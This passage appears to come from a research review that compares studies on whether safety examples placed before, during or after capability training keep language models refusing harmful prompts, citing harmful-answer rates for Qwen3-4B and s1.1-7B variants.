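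These results are compatible with the 50-example test, which had no later stage, because they don't show that mixed training fails while the safety data is present. But they raise the question of whether so few examples are generally enough. Safety examples made up 10% of Zhang and colleagues' mix, twice the share that Yong and Bach used, yet Zhang and colleagues' models were much less safe straight after mixed training. One likely reason is that Yong and Bach started with a model that could already refuse, so the examples only had to maintain that behaviour, whereas Zhang and colleagues' base models had to learn it. The two teams also used different response formats and tests, so the starting model may explain only part of the gap.

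The contrast with safety midtraining is harder to explain, because those models also began as base models and were then trained on 10,000 general examples without safety data. Zhao and colleagues used far more safety data, with harmful prompts making up about a quarter of the mix, and included reasoning in every response. Their later examples were also closer to the model's own writing. Any of these differences could have made safety last longer.

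### What the comparisons say about order

Changing the order of stages usually changes other things too. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same capability and safety examples, with the same settings and number of passes. The copies would differ only in whether the safety examples came before, during or after the capability stage.

Zhao and colleagues ran a closely related experiment on Qwen3-4B, using the same reasoning data for either ordinary imitation training or midtraining. The harmful-answer rate was 22.8% after imitation training and 7.5% after midtraining. Adding an imitation stage after midtraining lowered it to 5.4%. They conclude that midtraining makes the same data more effective.

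But in the first two cases, the model was trained on this data directly after pretraining, so the experiment compared two ways of training on the data rather than earlier and later training. The midtraining procedure, for example, trains the model to predict every token, including those in the user's prompt. The result is useful to developers choosing a procedure, but it doesn't show that safety training works better when it comes earlier.

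Two versions of s1.1-7B come closer to isolating the effect of training order. Both used the same Qwen model, the same 1,000 reasoning examples and safety examples from STAR-1. Yong and Bach mixed the reasoning and safety examples, while Xie and colleagues added the safety examples afterwards. Mixing preserved accuracy better, but the teams used different settings, tests and numbers of safety examples. A single team could easily remove those differences, since both datasets are small and public.

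The best position for safety data may also depend on what the model has already learned. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, leaving safety prompts and rewards out of GRPO made the final model 13.2 points less safe when training started from the base version of Qwen3-4B. When it started from the midtrained version, the difference was only 1.4 points.
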